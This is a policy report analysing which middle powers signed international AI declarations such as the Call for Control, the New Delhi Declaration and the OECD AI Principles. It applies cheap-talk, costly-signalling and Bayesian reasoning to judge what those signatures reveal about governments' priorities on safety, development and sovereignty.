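# What middle powers' signatures on international AI declarations reveal

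## Middle powers and the international texts on AI

International texts on artificial intelligence (AI) are the declarations, recommendations, resolutions and treaties in which governments set out how countries and companies should develop and use AI. Governments have produced more than twenty since 2019, nearly all of them soft law, which states commitments without making them legally binding. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so other governments have little control over how those models are developed, and much of whatever influence they have comes through such texts. This applies most to middle powers, countries with considerable international power but no AI industry to match those of the United States and China.

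Middle powers have signed some international texts on AI and not others. South Africa is a good case for testing whether these choices show what a government wants from AI. On 21 September 2026, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Call for Control, a leaders' statement that Norway and Finland started. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its signatories want evaluation by independent experts and mandatory testing before release.

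Seven months earlier, India had collected endorsements for the New Delhi Declaration, a summit text mostly about access to AI and economic growth. South Africa is not on the full list of endorsers that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, printed with its *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Like South Africa, Türkiye is missing from the Indian list, although its foreign minister also signed the Call for Control.

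The rest of South Africa's record fits badly with reading this as a sign that its government cares more about safety than about development. On 12 September 2026, nine days before the Call for Control, the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes South Africa, adopted a different "New Delhi Declaration". In it, they recognised AI as an immense opportunity for growth and sustainable development, as Zhang (2026) reported in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. South Africa was therefore willing to back development language in a group chaired by India. Its absence from the February list may also have a more ordinary explanation. A list of endorsers depends partly on the host, and India's IT minister held the text back for a day because, he told reporters, "We are just trying to maximise the number" (eNCA, 2026). The list would also look the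 same whether a delegation lacked authority to sign that weekend or its government objected to the wording.

A list of signatories can show that a state accepted a text, when it did so, and which other states did too. To infer the state's priorities, a researcher also has to explain when a signature is informative and check what the government did afterwards.

### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of a middle power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that writers have usually relied on some mix of material strength, regional influence, conduct in international institutions and a country's own description of itself. These criteria pick out different countries. By material strength (the size of the economy, the population and the armed forces),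 Indonesia and Saudi Arabia qualify easily and Norway is marginal. By conduct, Norway is close to a model case because its diplomats work so much on mediation and coalition-building. Self-description includes countries such as Australia and South Korea, whose governments have long called themselves middle powers, and tends to exclude India, whose ministers prefer to speak of a leading power.

Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Schwab and colleagues start from the analyst Anton Leicht's definition of middle powers as the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. They object that this leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier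 developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how others deploy models. A country meets the first condition if, as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. A government in that position cannot regulate at the point where a model acquires its abilities.

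Chatham House, the London policy institute, also defines middle powers by their intentions. They cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) emphasises the gap instead, noting that no middle power can match the two leaders across the whole "stack" of chips, computing power, models and applications. Spending figures make this hard to dispute. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, while the EU's tender for large AI computing centres, which opened in July, is backed by up to 10 billion euros of public money.

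The rest of this report uses a compromise among these definitions. A middle power is a state with real weight in diplomacy, industry or research that cannot match the United States or China in AI. "Real weight" is a matter of judgement and can be contested, as three countries show.

France and the United Kingdom both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, so by the older material criteria they are great powers, though diminished ones. France also has Mistral AI, which trains and releases general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues therefore treat France as a boundary case, along with Canada, the home of Cohere, but keep both in the group because the two firms' models fall below the computing line by outside estimates. The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind runs its research from London but belongs to an American company, and the government's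 AI Security Institute tests frontier models at a depth that few other states can manage. Chatham House still counts France and the United Kingdom as middle powers, which seems right in AI, since neither could replace its American suppliers.

India is hard to classify as a middle power because of its size and ambition. It is the world's most populous country and a nuclear power. Nachiappan (2026), in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, describes a government using the summit to refocus global AI governance on access and the inclusion of the Global South while deepening supply-chain partnerships. Middle powers typically convene others in this way, but a state that wants to be a great power might do the same. India meets the definition above because it can't currently match the two leaders in AI. Still, a pattern that appears only when India, France or the United Kingdom is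 included deserves less trust than one that holds without them.

### Eighteen states

The comparison of the texts covers a sample of 18 countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Norway, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Thirteen belong to the G20.

The list of eighteen countries is fixed in advance because signatory totals are misleading. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) gives 29 governments for the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 61 countries for the Paris Statement of 2025 and 88 for New Delhi. The increase could mean that development texts are more popular than safety texts, or equally that Britain held a small meeting, whereas more than 100 countries took part in India's. Following the same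 countries through every text removes some of this confusion and shows which of them did not sign, which a study that starts from the signatories will miss.

A state missing from a declaration may have been free to sign and chosen not to, or it may never have been asked. At the 2024 Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, and none of the ten was African or Latin American. Kenya had no seat in the leaders' session that produced the statement, so its missing signature is not evidence of its views.

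These eighteen states are a selection, and a different eighteen would give somewhat different proportions. The sample includes one Latin American country and two African ones, and it omits some instructive cases. Kazakhstan, for example, signed up to both an American-led and a Chinese-led initiative in 2026, as Brookings points out.

### Kinds of text and what they bind a state to

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes two ways AI reached the diplomatic agenda. Existing organisations such as the OECD, UNESCO and the UN added it to their work, and governments set up new forums solely for AI, of which the summit series is the best known. Companies and campaign groups have taken part in both, but according to Natorski, states kept control of decisions about agendas, negotiation and implementation. What states commit to depends a good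 deal on the kind of text.

Summit declarations are not legally binding on states, and the New Delhi Declaration commits its endorsers to especially little. They "take note of" voluntary initiatives six times, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without approving them. A government could endorse the text and ignore every initiative in it without breaking a promise. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

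A recommendation is a text adopted by an international organisation's governing body. It isn't binding either, but members can have procedural duties. UNESCO's constitution requires members to put each recommendation before the competent national authorities and to report on what they have done. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to its recommendation on AI. Because this takes a separate act, a non-member's adherence is more informative than a member's silence when the organisation adopts a text.

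UN members adopt General Assembly resolutions by vote or by consensus, not by signature. A resolution's recommendations to members are not binding, but the Assembly can also create bodies, as it did in August 2025 when it set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. Adoption by consensus is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since it means only that no government objected strongly enough to ask for a vote.

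A leaders' call is signed by named individuals. The Call for Control launched with 22 signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission. Ramaphosa signed as president, while the signatories from Türkiye and the Emirates were their foreign ministers. The call addresses its demands to companies, governments and UN members in general, and the signatories do not commit to carrying out any of them by a set date. A signatory's successor in office could abandon the call without any formal step. Both states and companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by reaffirming a "common responsibility" for advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and available to all.

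Only a treaty creates legal duties. A state that signs one must not undermine its purpose, and the treaty's obligations begin once the state has ratified it and it is in force. The main example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. Middle powers did not all have an equal part in writing it. Schwab and colleagues count eleven negotiating states from outside the Council, five of them Latin American and none African. A founding agreement is similar to a treaty, but through it a state joins a body instead of accepting rules for AI. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed one in July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative.

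A text's legal form is a poor guide to the political consequences of signing it, though. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI, began with a non-binding declaration. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August 2026. The draft tells recipients that signing the declaration is a commitment and is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent. If Washington did adopt that position, signing this non-binding declaration would have greater political consequences for a state than signing most treaties.

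### The texts in order

Two pairs of texts are easy to confuse by name. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 came from the AI summit, while the BRICS declaration of September 2026 covers general matters. The Paris Statement dates from the February 2025 summit, and the Paris Call, which some governments title the Paris Declaration, dates from November 2026. The latest text is the San Francisco Declaration, which ten countries, including India and the United States, signed (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

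| Date | Text | Issuer | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Recommendation on AI | OECD | Principles for trustworthy AI | Recommendation |
| Nov 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Ethics and human rights | Recommendation |
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action | Military AI summit, The Hague | Military AI | Summit declaration |
| Feb 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | United States | Military AI | Declaration open to other states |
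| Oct 2023 | Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct | G7 | Conduct of advanced AI developers | Leaders' statement |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom | Frontier risk | Summit declaration |
| Mar 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly | AI for sustainable development | Resolution |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Summit declaration |
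| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 | UN General Assembly | Building AI capacity | Resolution |
| Sept 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Treaty |
| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Military AI summit, Seoul | Military AI | Summit declaration |
| Sept 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | Digital cooperation, including AI | Annex to a resolution |
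| Dec 2024 | Resolution 79/239 | UN General Assembly | Military AI | Resolution |
| Feb 2025 | Paris Statement | AI Action Summit, France | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Summit declaration |
| Aug 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | UN General Assembly | Scientific panel and global dialogue | Resolution |
| Dec 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | United States and partners | AI supply chains | Declaration open to other states |
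| Feb 2026 | Summit text, A Coruña | Military AI summit, Spain | Military AI | Summit declaration |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | AI Impact Summit, India | Access, growth, AI for development | Summit declaration |
| June 2026 | AI Opportunity Statement | United States | AI opportunities | Declaration open to other states |
| July 2026 | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organisation | Founding states, on China's initiative | New international body | Founding agreement |
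| Sept 2026 | BRICS New Delhi Declaration | BRICS | General, with a passage on AI | Summit declaration |
| Sept 2026 | Call for Control | Norway, Finland and other leaders | Frontier risk | Leaders' call |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | States and companies, Paris | AI safety and security | Declaration |
| Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Pax Silica partners | AI supply chains | Declaration |

### Safety, development and sovereignty

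Three aims recur in these texts, and a government can give them different priority.

For frontier AI, safety means preventing severe harm such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control over a system. The Call for Control has the plainest wording: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, objects that global safety discussions focus on frontier risks and neglect harms already common in its region, such as targeted hate and discrimination. A government that shares this view may seem indifferent to safety when it is worried about other dangers.

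Development means using AI to raise incomes and improve skills and public services, and getting the computing power and models to do it. The New Delhi endorsers recognise the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources".

Sovereignty has two meanings in discussions of AI. In the New Delhi text, the endorsers promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", which protects each government from the others' rules. Chatham House uses "sovereign AI" to mean a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interest. The New Delhi clause does not supply any country with the chips for that. Sovereignty in this second sense became a practical concern in June 2026, when a US export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. According to Brookings, the company could not check nationality in real time,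 so it suspended the models for everyone until the controls ended.

A state can want to reduce frontier risk, gain access to AI's benefits and protect its sovereignty all at once, and most texts allow for this. The Call for Control asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and the New Delhi Declaration includes a passage on secure and trustworthy AI. A state's priorities become visible only where these aims conflict. The clearest example so far may be the last demand in the Call for Control, that UN members explore an international institution that could "enable verification". A government that put sovereignty first would have reason to hesitate over that demand, even if it was very worried about frontier risk.

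## What a signature can tell about a state

Most AI texts let a government sign without choosing between safety, development and sovereignty. It therefore takes an argument to get from a signature to a ranking of those aims, and people who read priorities off a list of signatories usually leave that argument unstated. It goes like this:

1. The state was free to sign or to decline.
2. The text favours one aim over the others.
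3. A state with different priorities would have acted differently.
4. So the state's choice shows how it ranks that aim.

### Objections to the premises

Some states are freer to decline than others. India could hardly have refused to endorse the declaration of its own summit, and neither could France with the Paris Statement. A host's decision to hold a summit and its choice of theme are more informative than its signature. Members of the European Union are also less free than they look, because they often settle a common position first. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all delegations had voted by 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, for the EU to endorse the Paris Statement. France, Germany and the Netherlands could still have declined to sign, but that would have been awkward, so their three signatures are weaker evidence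 than three separate decisions would be.

A declaration may not favour one aim, because diplomats want many signatures and so include something for everyone. States that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration accepted language on access, security and national sovereignty together, so governments that ranked these aims differently could each have found a reason to sign.

Mixed texts also make refusals ambiguous. The United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris Statement, and its spokesperson complained that the text offered too little of practical use on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. On that account, Britain refused because the text was too weak, so it would be wrong to score the refusal as hostility to governance. But the account may be incomplete. The United States didn't sign either, and neither government gave a reason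 at first, Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported.

The premise that other states would have acted differently is the weakest of the three, because governments sign and decline for reasons unrelated to a text's subject. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that several delegates at the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, told her that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue more generally that governments unsure of their standing with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose.

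Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, goes further and treats vagueness as a strategy. The paper studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", middle powers with both technical capacity and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. Nobody knows yet which suppliers and rules will win, and a wrong commitment could be hard to undo, so these governments delay, align with each side on selected issues and offer themselves as go-betweens. This is a form of hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. A hedging government's signature mostly shows that it wants to keep its options open.

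Three case studies can show that hedging exists, but not how often it decides a particular signature. Hedging is also only partly a rival explanation, because a government that refuses to depend on either power is acting on a view about sovereignty. A government's refusals deserve more attention if it signs most declarations.

### Acts that a list runs together

Even when the premises hold, a researcher has to know what a state did. Signing at launch is the clearest act, because the government commits itself before it can see how other governments and the press will react. Later signers have seen the reaction, but their delay is often due to slow paperwork. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi Declaration within three days of its publication, which is too soon to suggest much deliberation.

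Lists also stay open, so a missing name may be temporary. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported, just after the Call for Control launched in September 2026, that France had not signed it. Seven weeks later France was among the first signatories of the Paris Call on AI safety, according to the list in Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). It would have been wrong, or at least premature, to read France's absence in September as indifference to frontier risk.

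The New Delhi text makes it hard to tell a state that attended and declined to endorse from one that stayed away. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the preamble is written in the name of "the participants", but the list under it names only endorsers, so a delegation could be one of "the participants" without endorsing anything. The ministry's list is longer than the February ones but still lacks South Africa and Türkiye. Slow paperwork is therefore a less likely reason for their omission than it was in February, although the list doesn't show whether they objected to anything.

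Consensus adoption at the United Nations reveals little about any one member. Two other acts there are more informative:

- In a recorded vote, every member present faces the same question at the same moment and can vote for, vote against or abstain. This removes the problem of invitations, and it separates opposition from reluctance, which a list of signatories can't do.
- Co-sponsoring means putting a country's name on a draft before the Assembly adopts it. It is voluntary, so it resembles signing at launch. Co-sponsors need not have written any of the draft, however, and many add their names once adoption is certain.

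### How the counts drift

Published counts of signatories to the same text differ, sometimes by enough to change a conclusion. On the day of the Paris summit, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries had signed the Paris Statement. A day later, *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), from the Emirati outlet Aletihad, gave 61 as the number of countries both signing and attending. Climate Action, a sustainability organisation, counted 63 signatories by adding the EU and the African Union Commission to the 61 countries, and HCAMag counted 64. Attendance figures also differ. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, mentions over 90 other countries at the summit, while the Statement refers to participants from over 100.

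Reports on the New Delhi declaration also counted countries and organisations inconsistently. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) listed 86 countries and, separately, two international organisations on 21 February. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gave 81 nations in its headline but 88 countries and organisations in its text. When the total reached 91, including two organisations, The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called them all nations in its headline. The undated list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries, 90 of them states.

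Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, counted 35 signatories among the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit. By 26 February there were 40, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45. The trade publication Capacity reversed the result in *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), reporting that about a third of the world's nations had declined to sign. The 35 signatories were about 41% of the countries attending.

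Leaders' statements add a further complication because individuals sign them. The launch list of the Call for Control includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the president of the European Commission, so *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports more leaders than countries. A day later the total had risen from 20 countries to 21, plus the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). States are a minority of the Paris Call's signatories, which Anadolu Agency lists as six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups.

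A few rules keep comparisons between texts honest:

1. Count states, and give organisations and companies separately. Count a state once, however many of its leaders sign.
2. Take names from the host's official list, not from a headline total.
3. Date every count. Use the launch list to ask who moved early and the latest list to ask who ever signed.
4. Write "declined" only if the state was free to sign. Otherwise write "absent".
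5. Keep votes, co-sponsorships and consensus adoptions out of signature totals.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Counting signatures carefully doesn't help if they reveal nothing about the states that signed. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, nobody can check it, and it doesn't bind the sender. Most summit declarations fit this description closely. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey.

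In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If both wanted the same action, the sender could tell the truth. If the sender would prefer a somewhat different action, it has a reason to distort the message, and because the receiver knows this, exact messages stop being believable. Coarse messages can still be believed. The sender in effect divides the possibilities into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more intervals there can be.

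Their worked example can be applied to a declaration on frontier risk. Suppose a government's real concern about the risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the government wants its partners to act as though the value were higher by *b*. It can then send at most *N* distinct messages that its partners can believe, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

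- With *b* = 0.05, *N* is 3. The believable messages are "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47".
- With *b* = 0.1, *N* is 2, and the dividing line is at 0.3.
- With *b* = 0.25 or more, *N* is 1, so partners should ignore the message altogether.

The strongest message covers the widest range of governments, because those with a motive to exaggerate want to send it. A government can only sign or not sign, so at best its partners learn which side of some threshold it is on. The model doesn't guarantee even that, because it always allows an outcome in which receivers ignore every message and senders have no reason to choose theirs carefully.

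Crawford and Sobel's theorem has held up. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof and left the theorem unchanged. Later economists have mostly questioned the assumption that senders face no penalty for misleading people. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) added a second channel in which misreporting is penalized, and showed that the model approaches pure cheap talk as the penalty shrinks. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik found that senders who are penalized for lying still inflate their claims, and that those near the top of the scale all send the same highest message. Strongly worded declarations with many signatories seem to fit this pattern.

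Political scientists have been more interested in costly signals, which are believable because a state with other aims would find them expensive to send. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can tie hands by making a public commitment that would bring punishment, chiefly from an audience at home, if it were broken. Or the leader can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, that can't be recovered whatever happens next. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

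A summit declaration does little to bind a leader and requires little spending up front. Hardly any voters will remember that their government endorsed one, so the leader remains free to change course, and the only sunk cost is the delegation's travel. Building a government institute that can test frontier models, as Britain has done, is much closer to a sunk cost.

Slantchev (2005), as summarised by Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*, objected to Fearon's account because mobilising troops is expensive and also improves the chances of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. In Slantchev's model of this, the result that leaders never bluff no longer held. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more mechanisms. A state pays installment costs over time, such as the yearly budget of a testing institute. It pays reducible costs at the start but can recover some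 of them if it follows through. A laboratory built to check compliance with a future AI standard might be an example, since it is useful only if the standard is adopted. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

Martin applies the same reasoning to joining an international institution. One state decides whether to join. A second state then decides whether to cooperate with it, and the first state either keeps its word or breaks it. The second state can't tell in advance whether the first is reliable. If joining requires no sacrifice, reliable and unreliable states both join, and the second state learns nothing from it. It cooperates only if it already thought the first state was likely enough to be reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second state gains 2 from successful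 cooperation and loses 3 from a broken promise. It then cooperates only if it puts the probability that the first state is reliable above 3/(2 + 3), or 60%.

A cost of entry can make joining an agreement evidence that a state is reliable. Say that cooperation is worth 4 to a reliable state, and that joining and then cheating is worth 2 to an unreliable one after any penalty. If the entry cost is 1, both kinds of state have a reason to join. If it is 3, only reliable states join, so joining identifies them. If it is 5, nobody joins. The designers of an agreement have to set the cost in the middle range, and Martin stresses how easily they can set it too low or too high.

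This explains much of the difference between AI texts. Endorsing the New Delhi Declaration requires almost nothing of a state, so states of every kind can endorse it. Joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, would require a major sacrifice if Washington did tell members to stay out of rival bodies. Treaties fall in between, and most of their burden comes at ratification. Martin cites Haftel (2007), which found that foreign investment responded to bilateral investment treaties only when both states had ratified them, so investors, who had money at stake, did not treat signatures alone as informative.

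### Updating an estimate after a signature

How far a signature should move an estimate depends on how much more often one kind of state signs than another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form, for a text on frontier safety, it reads:

> odds after the signature = odds before × (share of safety-first states that sign ÷ share of other states that sign)

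The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the signature is worthless as evidence.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain government puts safety first. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that 60% of safety-first states sign texts like this one and 15% of other states do. The likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4, so a signature raises the odds to about 1.71, a probability of about 63%. If the government refuses to sign, the ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47, and the odds fall to about 0.20, a probability of about 17%.

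In this example, a signature changes the estimate more than a refusal does. When a text is so mild that almost any state would sign it, a refusal changes the estimate more. If 95% of safety-first states and 85% of the others sign, a signature raises the estimated probability that a state is safety-first from 30% to only 32%, while a refusal lowers it to 12.5%.

An absence from the list is weaker evidence when some states were never invited to sign. Using the earlier shares of 60% and 15%, assume that half of each kind of state never received an invitation and that the researcher can't tell which. Then 70% of safety-first states and 92.5% of the others are missing from the list. By the formula, an absence now lowers the estimate only to about 24%, instead of 17%.

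A second signature on a similar text doesn't justify multiplying by 4 again, which would give 87%, unless the second decision was independent of the first, and it usually isn't. A foreign ministry that has cleared one text on AI safety will clear the next one more easily, and the same friendly governments will be asking it to sign.

The formula is sound, but nobody has measured the shares that go into it. A researcher would have to use other evidence, such as laws and budgets, to identify which governments put safety first, and then check how often those governments and the others signed. Until then the shares are guesses, but they are useful because anyone who reads meaning into a signature has to state how often governments with other priorities would also have signed.

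### Measuring surprise

Measuring how surprising a state's choice is requires no guesses about its motives. If a share *p* of the states that could sign made the same choice, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A choice that half the states made carries 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. One that a quarter made carries 2 bits, and one that all of them made carries none.

The table applies this to A Coruña, where most participants did not sign, and to New Delhi, where most did, using first the launch counts and then the latest official lists. The Pioneer reports that about 118 countries participated in New Delhi.

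| Text and list | States signing | States taking part | Bits for signing | Bits for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Coruña, at launch | 35 | 85 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| A Coruña, latest list | 45 | 85 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| New Delhi, 21 February 2026 | 86 | about 118 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| New Delhi, latest list | 90 | about 118 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Far fewer states refused to sign at New Delhi than signed, so a refusal there is more informative than a signature. At A Coruña in February, signers were in the minority until ten late signatures made them a slight majority. These figures assume that every signatory took part in the summit, which is less certain for the late signers.

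The surprise of a signature, measured in bits, can help a researcher decide what to investigate, but it doesn't measure how strongly the signature indicates a government's priorities. In the invented Bayes example, 28.5% of all states sign, so a signature carries 1.8 bits of surprise, and it quadruples the odds that the government puts safety first. If 28.5% of safety-first states and 28.5% of all the others had signed, the surprise would still be 1.8 bits, but the odds wouldn't change.

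The measure also treats all states as equally likely to sign, but they aren't. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 members are on the latest A Coruña list, so compared with other EU members, Germany's signature carries only about 0.3 bits of information, while a member's absence carries about 2.4. Kenya has no comparable bloc on that list, so its signature is probably more surprising than the table suggests. How much more depends on which states it is compared with, and choosing them requires a judgement about Kenya.

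## Shared principles at the OECD, UNESCO and the United Nations

Accepting a text does not distinguish a state from others if every state accepts it. The OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI come close to this, since most of the eighteen states have accepted all of them. They are still worth examining because some governments went further than others. A few adhered to the OECD text from outside the organisation or volunteered for a UNESCO review, and in February 2026 the United States forced a vote in which its allies could not stay vague about their positions.

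### The OECD Principles

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI systems cover inclusive growth and sustainable development; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Its five recommendations for governments are to invest in research, support data and computing infrastructure, adapt their rules, prepare workers and cooperate internationally.

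The text covers both safety and development, and the OECD's ministers discouraged ranking one above the other by calling the principles complementary and saying they should be "considered as a whole". The OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry out both the principles and the recommendations.

Ministers revised the OECD AI Principles in May 2024. The change most relevant to frontier risk is a new paragraph on control, which states that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The Call for Control rests on the same idea, but the OECD's "as appropriate" gives whoever runs the system a great deal of discretion. Ministers also added language on misuse, disinformation and environmental sustainability.

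Ten of the eighteen states belong to the OECD: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. All ten, along with Brazil, a non-member, were among the 42 governments that adopted the principles at launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. Singapore had adopted them by December 2023, when the OECD (2024) counted eight non-member adherents in a progress report. Saudi Arabia did so in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Thirteen of the eighteen have therefore adopted the principles, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates have not.

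The list of five is very likely right but not certain, because the totals don't match. In May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, made up of its 38 members, eight non-members and the European Union. Its overview page still lists 47, although Saudi Arabia should have made it 48. Saudi Gazette reported ten non-member adherents, which fits if it included the EU. If it didn't, one more country has joined, and it could be one of the five.

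### Adhering from outside

The Recommendation invites non-members to adhere, but only nine of the 155 United Nations members outside the OECD, about 6%, are known to have done so. By the measure of surprise used for the summit declarations, adhering from outside the OECD carries about 4.1 bits and not adhering carries less than 0.1. Kenya's absence is therefore what one would expect of almost any non-member, but the decisions of Brazil, Singapore and Saudi Arabia to adhere need explaining.

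Saudi Arabia may have adhered to the Recommendation because it wanted to join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that fifteen founders launched in 2020 and that merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country that wants to join must adhere to the Recommendation, play a proactive role in responsible AI, be able to nominate experts and pay 20,000 euros a year. The OECD records that Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, eight months after adhering. The dues are far too small to deter a government that doesn't mean what it signs, so this is a weak signal in Martin's sense. Saudi Arabia is also an absolute monarchy that has accepted a text on democratic values, which is a good reason not to assume the wording describes an adherent's own priorities.

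India's government has repeatedly backed the content of the OECD Recommendation on AI without adhering to it. India was a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020, whose launch statement supports shared values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". It also chaired GPAI when the partnership's merger with the OECD was announced in New Delhi. GPAI's older entry rules let applicants that had not adhered to the Recommendation endorse an annexed set of principles instead.

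In June 2019, a month after the OECD published its AI principles, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from them. India, Indonesia and South Africa, three of the five non-adherents, belong to the G20 and so accepted much the same ideas. If these governments object to anything, it is more likely to be the OECD as a venue than the principles.

*Shaping the Future of AI*, from the development research programme K4D, describes the OECD as offering low- and middle-income countries no forum for negotiation, which may help explain why some have not adhered to its AI principles. The paper overstates the point by calling all OECD members high-income, since Colombia, Mexico and Türkiye are not, but non-members that adhere do accept a text that others negotiated. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brazil and Egypt adhered anyway.

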